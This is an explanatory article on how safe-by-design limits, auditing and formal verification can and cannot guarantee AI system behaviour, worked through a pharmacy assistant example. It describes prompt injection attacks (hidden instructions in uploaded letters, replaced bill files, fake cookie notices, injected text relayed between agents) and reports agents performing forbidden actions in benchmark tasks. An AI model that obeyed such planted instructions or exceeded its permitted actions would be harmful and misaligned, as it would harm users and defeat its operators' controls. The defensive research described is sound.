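# Safe-by-design engineering and verifiable auditing of AI systems: what they can guarantee and what they cannot

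## What does it mean to guarantee what an AI system will do?

Safe-by-design engineering and verifiable auditing are two ways to gain justified confidence in how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves. Safe-by-design engineers build a system so that its structure rules out certain failures or keeps them within bounds. In verifiable auditing, people independent of the company examine the system, or the company itself, and produce evidence that others can check. Both address the difference between what developers claim about a system and what outsiders can verify, which *Toward High-Assurance AI* calls the "integrity gap". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, argues that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

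Safe-by-design engineering and verifiable auditing both end in a guarantee, which is a claim that a named system has a stated property under stated conditions, with stated strength and evidence. A guarantee in engineering always has limits, even though the word in everyday speech means a promise without exceptions. Most disputes about AI guarantees are about where those limits lie.

### Why a language model's outputs are hard to predict

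Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works from billions of numbers called weights, which a training process adjusted using huge amounts of text. Nobody wrote down what the model should do with a particular question. It produces its answer in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. There are too many possible answers to test one by one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations only 20 tokens long.

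The probabilities also depend on context, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including its instructions, the earlier conversation, and any documents the software has fetched. If a customer mentions kidney disease in her first message, that changes the probability of every word the model writes afterwards.

Switching off the random draw, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, removes much of the variation but not all. An experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with the draw switched off. The answers from a solo run and a batch of eight identical prompts first differed at the 58th token. Three larger batches matched the solo run, so the experiment shows that such differences can occur, but not how often.

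Randomness is a smaller obstacle to guaranteeing a model's output than new inputs are. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is fully determined once an operator fixes the weights, the context, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. But an operator who can replay yesterday's answer exactly still can't predict how the model will answer the next customer, who will phrase the question differently.

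### The model and the system around it

A model on its own only turns text into more text. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that official definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly at the boundary between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Where the boundary is drawn can affect who is blamed. In a Chinese case over the chatbot application AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and did not fault the underlying model, reasoning that components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

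An online pharmacy might have an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and can place refill orders. The model writes the text. The surrounding software gives the model its instructions, looks up the customer's prescription, extracts any order from the text and sends it to the dispensary. A stray token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but it can change how many tablets a customer receives if it falls in the part of the text that the software reads as an order.

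A real counterpart to this example is Doctronic, an AI service that has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026 under a state programme that relaxes certain rules for trials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service covers about 190 medicines and charges four dollars a renewal, with human review withdrawn in stages. It also cites company data that the Utah broadcaster KUER published in October, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

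The pharmacy wants to promise two things about its assistant. Property A is that no order exceeds the prescribed quantity, and Property B is that no answer contains dangerous dosing advice.

### The five parts of a guarantee

The claim "our assistant is safe" is too vague to check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier. A usable claim about it names the classifier, the accuracy it must maintain, and the disturbance, such as visual noise of a stated severity. Evidence about noise doesn't show how the classifier handles fog or blur. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), which covers AI agents that work with databases, asks for a certificate that records the obligation, the kind of guarantee, the components one has to trust, and the assumptions. Together, these requirements give a guarantee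 five parts: the system, the property, the conditions, the strength of the guarantee, and the evidence for it. The pharmacy might fill them in as follows.

| Part | A guarantee for property A | A guarantee for property B |
|---|---|---|
| System | The current release of the order software, with the live prescription database | The model, its instructions and its filters, in the version now in use |
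| Property | No order exceeds the quantity that the prescription still allows | No answer gives dosing advice that either of two reviewing pharmacists considers dangerous |
| Conditions | Every order passes through this software; the database is correct | Customers go on asking the sort of questions they asked last month |
| Strength | Holds for every possible order | Fewer than about 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
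| Evidence | A proof that a computer can recheck | 3,000 answers drawn at random from last month's, none of them dangerous in the pharmacists' view |

Companies and their critics most often overlook the system and the conditions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) stresses that a proof about a program also depends on the system in the proof matching the system in service. If the pharmacy adds a second ordering route for telephone customers and forgets to send it through the same software, the proof remains valid but property A fails. Conditions can also stop holding. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the models, the software around them and users' behaviour keep changing. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold.

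### Why property A has an exact statement and property B does not

Let *q* be the quantity in an order and *r* the quantity that the prescription still allows when the order is placed. Property A is *q* ≤ *r* for every order. Both numbers are in the pharmacy's records, and a few lines of code can compare them. A precise statement like this of what a system must or must not do, which someone can check the system against, is called a specification. Whoever writes one has to make decisions that the English sentence left open. For example, two orders of 30 tablets against a single prescription for 30 are each acceptable alone, so *r* has to fall after every order.

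The formula is exact, but it applies only to records. If a doctor types 60 when she means 30, an order of 60 will comply. Zhang makes the same distinction for databases in general: a system can certify claims about what its data contain, but never claims about the world the data describe.

The first difficulty with property B is defining "dangerous". "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day" is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, but it could badly harm a small child, or an adult already taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. Whether the advice is dangerous depends on who follows it, and the assistant has only the information that person provides. An answer can also do harm by leaving something out, such as an interaction with another drug.

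The pharmacy could replace B with something a program can check, such as that no answer names a daily dose above the maximum on the label. This check would be useful, but it would always pass the paracetamol sentence, whether or not a child is involved. A person has to judge how much of the original concern the substitute covers. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses the proof-checking language Lean to find better algorithms for running AI models, faces the same problem even in a much tidier field. Lean checks a proof against the problem statement, but a human must confirm that the statement means what people in the field mean. *AutoAssumption* also describes a limit on proof that closely fits the pharmacy's case. One can prove that an algorithm uses less memory, but the quality of a language model's answers has to be measured, because it depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully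 understands.

Safety research in general shares this difficulty. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observe that much of it assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". They expect usable specifications to be developed domain by domain, as they have been in environmental and financial law. Medicine is presumably one of the easier domains, since it has dose limits and drug interaction tables. But a precise specification may not settle whether a system is acceptable. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that a given score indicated the same risk regardless of race.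 Both definitions of fairness were precise, but they led to opposite verdicts on the same data.

### Four strengths of guarantee

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Such a proof covers every input in a stated set. For property A, the set can be all the text the model could ever produce, because the order software compares two numbers whatever the model wrote.

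A statistical bound limits how often something goes wrong across a population of cases. The pharmacy's figure for B, under 1 in 1,000, is one such bound, and an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a month could meet it while giving nearly a hundred dangerous ones. Zhang says that confusing statements about one output with statements about a population is a common source of overclaiming. A customer who has just received an answer about ibuprofen can learn from the bound that the assistant's answers are seldom dangerous, but not whether hers is.

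A test result shows what happened in the cases somebody tried. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the physicians were the company's own. Using the 91% to bound future errors would require further assumptions, most importantly that later patients resemble the early ones. Doctronic has also publicly reported 97% agreement with doctors, but the two figures can't be compared without knowing which cases and months the 97% covers.

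Evidence about process concerns how people built or supervised the system. Under the Utah pilot's design, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. An examiner with the records could confirm that these reviews took place. That would be a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it would not measure how many occur.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, rejects ranking the four on a single scale, because a proof of a narrow property is not stronger than a statistical bound on a broad one. This is surely right for the pharmacy's customers, since a flawless proof of A does nothing for someone who takes the wrong dose on the assistant's advice. A comparison does make sense when the specification is the same. A sound proof-checker then lets through no violations, which is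 better than any nonzero error rate, but it may also reject most of the legitimate cases. Order software that refused every order would satisfy property A, so a guarantee that something bad never happens needs to come with a figure for how often the system does its job.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

An evaluation is a test of a model's or system's behaviour or abilities. An audit is an independent examination of a system or organisation against stated claims or criteria, and it ends in a conclusion. The company being audited is the auditee. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish the two by the judgement an audit requires, since the auditor has to decide whether the observations from a test, together with logs, documents and other records, are adequate for the claim. Asking the assistant 3,000 dosing questions is an evaluation. An auditor would also want to know who chose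 the questions and whether the tested version is the one customers use.

An audit may be followed by certification, which *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) describes as the step that documents the confidence the audit has produced. Assurance is the degree of such confidence that outsiders can reasonably have. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of it, called AI Assurance Levels. They also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower task that auditors actually take on.

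How much an auditor can conclude depends partly on access. The usual terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapts and extends them for AI:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs, nothing more. At the pharmacy that means typing questions and placing trial orders.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, for example the probabilities the model assigned to each token.
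- White-box access opens the model fully, including its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: documents, code, data, logs and staff.

Definitions of these access levels vary somewhat. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, count training data as part of white-box access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box, and academic researchers and civil society groups only black-box. No level is best for every question. An auditor with complete access to the model's weights would learn almost nothing about property A, which depends on the order software and its database.

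### Where "safe by design" comes from

The idea is older than modern AI and comes from chemical engineering. In 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane vapour leaked from a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and exploded. The process converted only a little of its raw material on each pass, so the plant held and recirculated a large stock of hot, flammable liquid. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Designers had been accepting whatever amount of dangerous material a process required, then adding equipment to contain it. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether they needed the material at all.

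Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, illustrates the idea with fire. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to replace it. Building with a material that does not burn removes the possibility of fire. Hendershot (2012), in *Inherently Safer Design*, adds procedural measures such as training and operating rules, and insists that a design is safer only with respect to a specific hazard. Sometimes the hazard cannot be removed because it is the property that people want, as with petrol, which is useful because it burns. Similarly, a language model's ability to answer any question in free prose makes the assistant worth having, but is also why property B is so hard to secure.

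Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with active measures, such as alarms, interlocks and automatic shutdowns, and with how reliably they must work. Its methods were developed for software whose rules people had written. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) concludes that conventional engineering safety standards do not carry over directly to machine learning, and notes that the relevant industrial standards therefore suggest restricting the conditions in which a learned component may operate.

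Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had already tried to apply the whole tradition of safety engineering to machine learning. For inherently safe design, which he illustrated with an airship that contains no hydrogen, he proposed using models that people can interpret and excluding input features with no causal link to the outcome. For safe failure, he proposed a model that withholds an answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a human. He also listed audits among the procedural safeguards.

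LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since applied the phrase more broadly, to the training of the model itself. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that learns only to estimate probabilities and is never rewarded for the consequences of its answers. LawZero presents its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses only one hazard, that the predictor develops goals of its own. The argument does not cover human misuse or honest mistakes.

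Kletz's narrower sense is more useful for property A. If the pharmacy lets the model propose a quantity and uses software to check it against the prescription, it has added a control that has to work every time. It could instead give the model an order form with no quantity field, so that a refill always repeats the amount on the prescription. The model then could not put too many tablets in a single order.

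## What can be guaranteed by building limits into the system around the model?

An order form with no quantity field protects customers only if the assistant has to use the form. A language model writes free text, so something outside the model must make it use the form. Without changing the model, engineers can restrict which tokens it may write, check each action before it takes effect, withhold permissions, and keep text written by strangers away from the part of the system that decides what to do. These limits don't rely on the model behaving well, so they can support guarantees that cover every output the model might produce.

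### Restricting what the model can write

The main technique is grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. The pharmacy's grammar might accept only the word "refill" followed by a prescription number. The model scores every token, but before the software draws one, a checking program sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Let *w* be the text so far, *v* a candidate token and *L* the set of well-formed strings. A correct checking program allows *v* after *w* exactly when there is some continuation *u* such that *wvu* is in *L*.

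*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with a grammar for sums. After "1", the program allows "+", because the model could go on to write "1+2". It does not allow ")", because there is no open bracket to close. After "(1", it allows both.

Doing this both correctly and quickly is hard. Tokens don't match a grammar's symbols one to one, since a token may hold half a word or two closing brackets, and the program has only milliseconds to check tens of thousands of them. Programmers therefore take shortcuts, and earlier work that Bhat and colleagues build on found that some of these let invalid outputs through while others blocked valid ones. Bhat and colleagues used Lean to prove that a corrected version of one algorithm, GreatGramma, allows exactly the right tokens. They also found a bug in the published version that could let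 the model stop in the middle of an unfinished symbol. Their proof assumes, among other things, that a space between two symbols never changes the meaning, which may fail for languages such as Python.

A model with a limited number of tokens may also run out before it finishes a string, even if the string could still be completed, as Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds*. Their decoder estimates in advance how far each partial string is from a finished one, and steers the model towards finishing in time. Orders at the pharmacy are short, so its software could discard any incomplete ones instead.

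The pharmacy can also have the grammar accept only the logged-in customer's prescription numbers, so the model cannot order anyone else's medicine. But if the customer has two prescriptions and asks for her blood pressure tablets, the model can still pick the other one. *STAGE* (2026), which tests models on turning text into structured records, also found that a grammar improved the structure of the output but not the correctness of its values when the model had not been trained on the task. For a model already trained on the task, adding the grammar lowered the accuracy of the values by two points.

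### Checking an order against the prescription

Suppose the pharmacy lets customers ask for part of a refill, so the form needs a quantity field after all. Property A, that no order exceeds the prescribed quantity, now depends on an ordinary program that examines each order, which security engineers call a reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to 1972 and describes how the monitor intercepts an action, evaluates it, and only then commits it.

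Take a prescription that still allows 30 tablets, and a model that proposes 60:

1. The order software intercepts the proposal. Nothing has reached the dispensary yet.
2. The checker looks up the remaining quantity, *r* = 30, in the pharmacy's own database. It takes no evidence from the conversation, so a customer who writes that her doctor has doubled the dose changes nothing.
3. The checker compares the proposed quantity, *q* = 60, with *r*. Since 60 is more than 30, it blocks the order and returns the reason to the model, which can propose 30 instead.
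4. If the new order is for 30, the checker subtracts 30 from *r* and then passes the order to the dispensary. A duplicate that arrives a moment later finds *r* = 0.

The checker has to block the order if the database doesn't respond or the quantity isn't a number. It also has to require *q* to be a positive whole number, because an order for −30 tablets satisfies the formula *q* ≤ *r*, and subtracting −30 would raise the remaining quantity from 30 to 60.

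With that rule added, the guarantee is easy to prove. Let *r*₀ be the quantity the doctor prescribed and *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ the orders that have passed. The remaining quantity is *r*₀ − (*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ). No order can pass if it would make this negative, so the total *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ never exceeds *r*₀, however the customer splits it up. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so it holds even if an attacker has complete control of what the model writes.

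### What the guarantee for property A rests on

The first requirement is a correct record, but a doctor's typing error or a compromised data source can make the record wrong. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, gives the example of a monitor that follows its lookup rule perfectly but gets the wrong address from a compromised directory.

The checker must also be correct, and formal verification can help show that it is. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker whose rules are written in Lean. It proves that the checker allows an action only when the rules permit it and refuses when data are missing or malformed. The proof doesn't show that these are the right rules. An AI tool drafted them from written company policies and people corrected them by hand, so a forgotten rule would go unnoticed. *Agenra*'s guarantees may also fail when actions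 arrive together, because its formal results assume that they arrive one at a time. If two orders for 30 tablets reach the pharmacy together, the system might read *r* = 30 for both before subtracting either, unless the database makes one wait.

Finally, there must be no other way to place orders, and only the pharmacy's own staff may alter the checker. Other routes are hardest to block when an agent can type commands directly into a computer. *Tether* (2026) notes that existing monitors assume actions are structured and have known effects, which may not be true of a typed command. LEANGUARD blocks any tool whose effect it cannot determine. Isolation can fail even at a leading laboratory, as it did in one of OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

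Where these requirements hold, the checker works as proved. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 1,390 conversations without the checker, and none with it. Task completion fell from 72.7% without the checker to 70.9% when it gave a reason for each refusal, and to 68.9% when it gave none. The drop to 70.9% could easily be chance.

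A checker can even make an agent more useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four short checking programs to the airline tasks, and the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In 78% of its failures without the checks, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. Wrongly cancelling a booking ruins the task, but if a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still try something else. The gain came almost entirely from one program, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another was right only 5% of the time. The programs also let an action through if the check itself crashed, which may be sensible for an airline experiment but would invalidate the pharmacy's guarantee.

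### Withholding permissions

The order checker is useless if the assistant can edit the prescription database, because the assistant could raise *r* to 60 and then order 60 tablets without failing the check. The remedy is least privilege, the old security principle that each component should have only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this to which tools an agent can use, at which step it can use them, which details it may fill in, what data it gets back, and what authority it can hand to another agent. The pharmacy's assistant only needs to read one customer's prescriptions and propose refills, so it shouldn't be able to see other customers' records, change a delivery address or send email.

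In practice, agents often have far more access than this. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it. Models also don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in which six picked a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. Asking the user to approve each step seems a weak substitute for limiting access, since the same paper cites a figure that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

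Tight permissions can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. They allowed the agents to read the customer's records but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks involved making a change. The telecom tasks rarely did, and their completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The effect on legitimate tasks therefore depends mainly on how well the permissions fit the work.

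### CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted text

Prompt injection can also lead to actions that every rule permits. A customer might upload a letter from her clinic and ask the assistant to reorder the medicine it mentions. If someone has hidden an instruction in the letter to order another of her medicines instead, the quantity check will allow the order. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years. He made an exception for CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

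CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. One, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. At the pharmacy, the program might fetch the letter, have the second model extract the name of a medicine, and order a refill of it. A hidden instruction in the letter to change the delivery address has no effect, because the program has no step that changes the address and the planner never reads the letter.

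The letter can still contain a false name. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks a set of policies before each action. The pharmacy could have a policy of refusing any order in which the medicine's name came from an uploaded document. That would stop the attack, but it would also block an honest customer who asked to order the medicine named in their letter.

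Estimates of how much these limits reduce usefulness vary widely. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Later runs found lower rates. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) repeated the banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of them with its policies switched off, but only 37.5% with them on. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, but Nikolaou and colleagues' results for a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, imply the same banking rate (6 of 16 tasks). Their results also imply that CaMeL completed about half of the whole benchmark.

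Splitting the work between two models itself makes agents fail more often. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL's policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures arose because the planner had to write the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a letter can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its plan. Stronger models seem to include more of the branches they need, so the drop in success rate may shrink as models improve.

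In return, attacks largely stop working. In the same researchers' tests on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every remaining success, an agent read poisoned text, correctly treated it as untrusted, and then included it in a message to a second agent, which mistook the message for an instruction from its user. The guarantee held for each agent individually but not for the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which no attack in their tests succeeded.

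Other 2026 work has strengthened the design. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any step runs, so their system can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring human approval before a drastic action. It caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote to test it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's labels. For example, the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged variable can therefore reveal information about the secret. They built an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that it prevents this kind of leak. An agent running on it completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

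Those two runs show a limit of the approach. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The data's origin did not distinguish the false bill from a real one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It prevented attackers from adding steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could still make the agent follow a branch that the planner had written for real notices.

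### How learned filters differ

Many companies rely instead on learned filters, which are models trained or instructed to classify text or proposed actions as acceptable or unacceptable. People often call both filters and structural limits "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether that concept is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. In that field's terms, a filter and an order checker are both active measures. But the order checker computes exactly whether *q* ≤ *r*, while a filter estimates how likely a text is to be dangerous, based on examples that may not resemble the next attack. Garby and colleagues say that inspecting text this way invites a new evasion for every detector and guarantees nothing.

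Filters also flag actions that are allowed. Sankar and colleagues had a language model review the conversations that LEANGUARD had supervised, then audited the ones it flagged. In 18 cases, the model had flagged switching on a customer's roaming service, although the company's records showed that the line was abroad and the action was allowed.

The two kinds of device also require different evidence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) placed a monitor around two small models and attacked each 156 times. Two attacks succeeded against one model and 12 against the other. All 14 came from the same task, in which the attacker falsified content that the monitor's rules could not check. The same set of attacks could succeed against both models, though at different rates. A filter's effectiveness, by contrast, has to be measured again for each new model. For property B, that no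 answer contains dangerous dosing advice, the pharmacy may have nothing better than a filter, in which case it can claim a measured error rate but not a proof.

### Why a permitted answer can still be wrong

Structural limits compare an output with something already written down, such as a grammar, a list of permissions or a prescription. They can't check whether a piece of advice is true, or wise for the person who asked, because no database records that. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that constraining output controls its form but not its content, so a reply can fit its template perfectly and still be false.

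LEANGUARD checks only actions, so it cannot stop an attack whose harm lies in the text of the answer. Five types of medical attack, including manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time when placed directly in the request.

The pharmacy could narrow the gap by letting the assistant choose only from answers that a pharmacist has written. The assistant could still choose the wrong answer for a customer, and it would lose most of its ability to deal with unusual questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this kind of tradeoff in a 2025 paper that Willison quotes. Their designs for resisting prompt injection deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

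Defenders of structural limits can reply that many serious harms require an action, and that actions can be bounded. Stealing money requires a payment to go through, for example, and leaking data requires an outgoing message. The pharmacy's assistant cannot send a customer more tablets than her doctor prescribed, however badly someone deceives it. The bounds can also draw on physical knowledge. *ConfGuard*, for instance, supervises agents that plan machine maintenance and rejects actions whose values are inconsistent with a calibrated physical model of the equipment.

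This reply is convincing for harm the system does directly, but much weaker when a person carries out the harmful step. A customer who follows the assistant's bad advice about paracetamol can buy the tablets in a supermarket, where the pharmacy's limits on orders don't apply.

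## What can be proved about the model itself?

Property B, that no answer contains dangerous dosing advice, depends on what the model writes, so a proof of it would have to cover the model's arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every step of that arithmetic, and researchers routinely prove theorems about it for small networks.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

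### A small network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + relu(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose an engineer needs to know that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs would leave infinitely many untested. Interval bound propagation covers them all at once by carrying ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

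1. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, this calculation neither proves nor refutes the property. The true maximum is 1, because the two differences can't both be positive, so at least one unit always outputs zero. The interval calculation lost that information in the third step, where it allowed both units to reach 1 at the same time.

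Splitting the problem into two cases recovers it. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ ≥ *x*₁, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Interval bounds are sound, but they are incomplete because they can leave a true property undecided, as they did here. Complete methods keep splitting the problem into smaller cases until they reach an answer or run out of time (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

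A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by keeping each bound as a formula in the original inputs. The CROWN method bounds each ReLU from above with a straight line. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, relu(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1. The inputs cancel and the bound is exact. In bigger networks, the gap between the line and the ReLU loosens the bound somewhat at every layer, so the leading tools compute these linear bounds first and split only the cases that remain undecided.

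Bounds computed with plain intervals quickly get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for part of the calculation to spread a network over two graphics processors. The final bounds for a two-layer network barely changed, but those for a six-layer network were off by more than 700, still sound but far too loose to be useful. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

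With splitting, each unit whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so *n* such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten units can give 1,024 cases, and 300 units can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method that always finds one or rules one out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

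That result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Katz and colleagues' tool delays each split until it is needed, and many splits are never needed. They used it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Distance, speed and course are physical quantities, so an engineer can write down exactly which situations the proof should cover.

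### How far verification had scaled by 2026

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Some problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark originally took days, but three tools now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

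The winner's results on six sets of problems show how weakly difficulty depends on size:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
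| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems undecided. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, multiply computed values by one another and use functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The test's designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. The comparison with VGG16 is a little unfair, because the designers had also removed the transformer problems that a simple method could solve, while some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel.

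Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier has to show that no small change to a particular photograph alters its classification. For the vision transformers, "small" means at most 1/255 of the full range in each colour value, which is too little for a person to notice. Each proof applies only to the photograph being verified and gives no assurance about other photographs.

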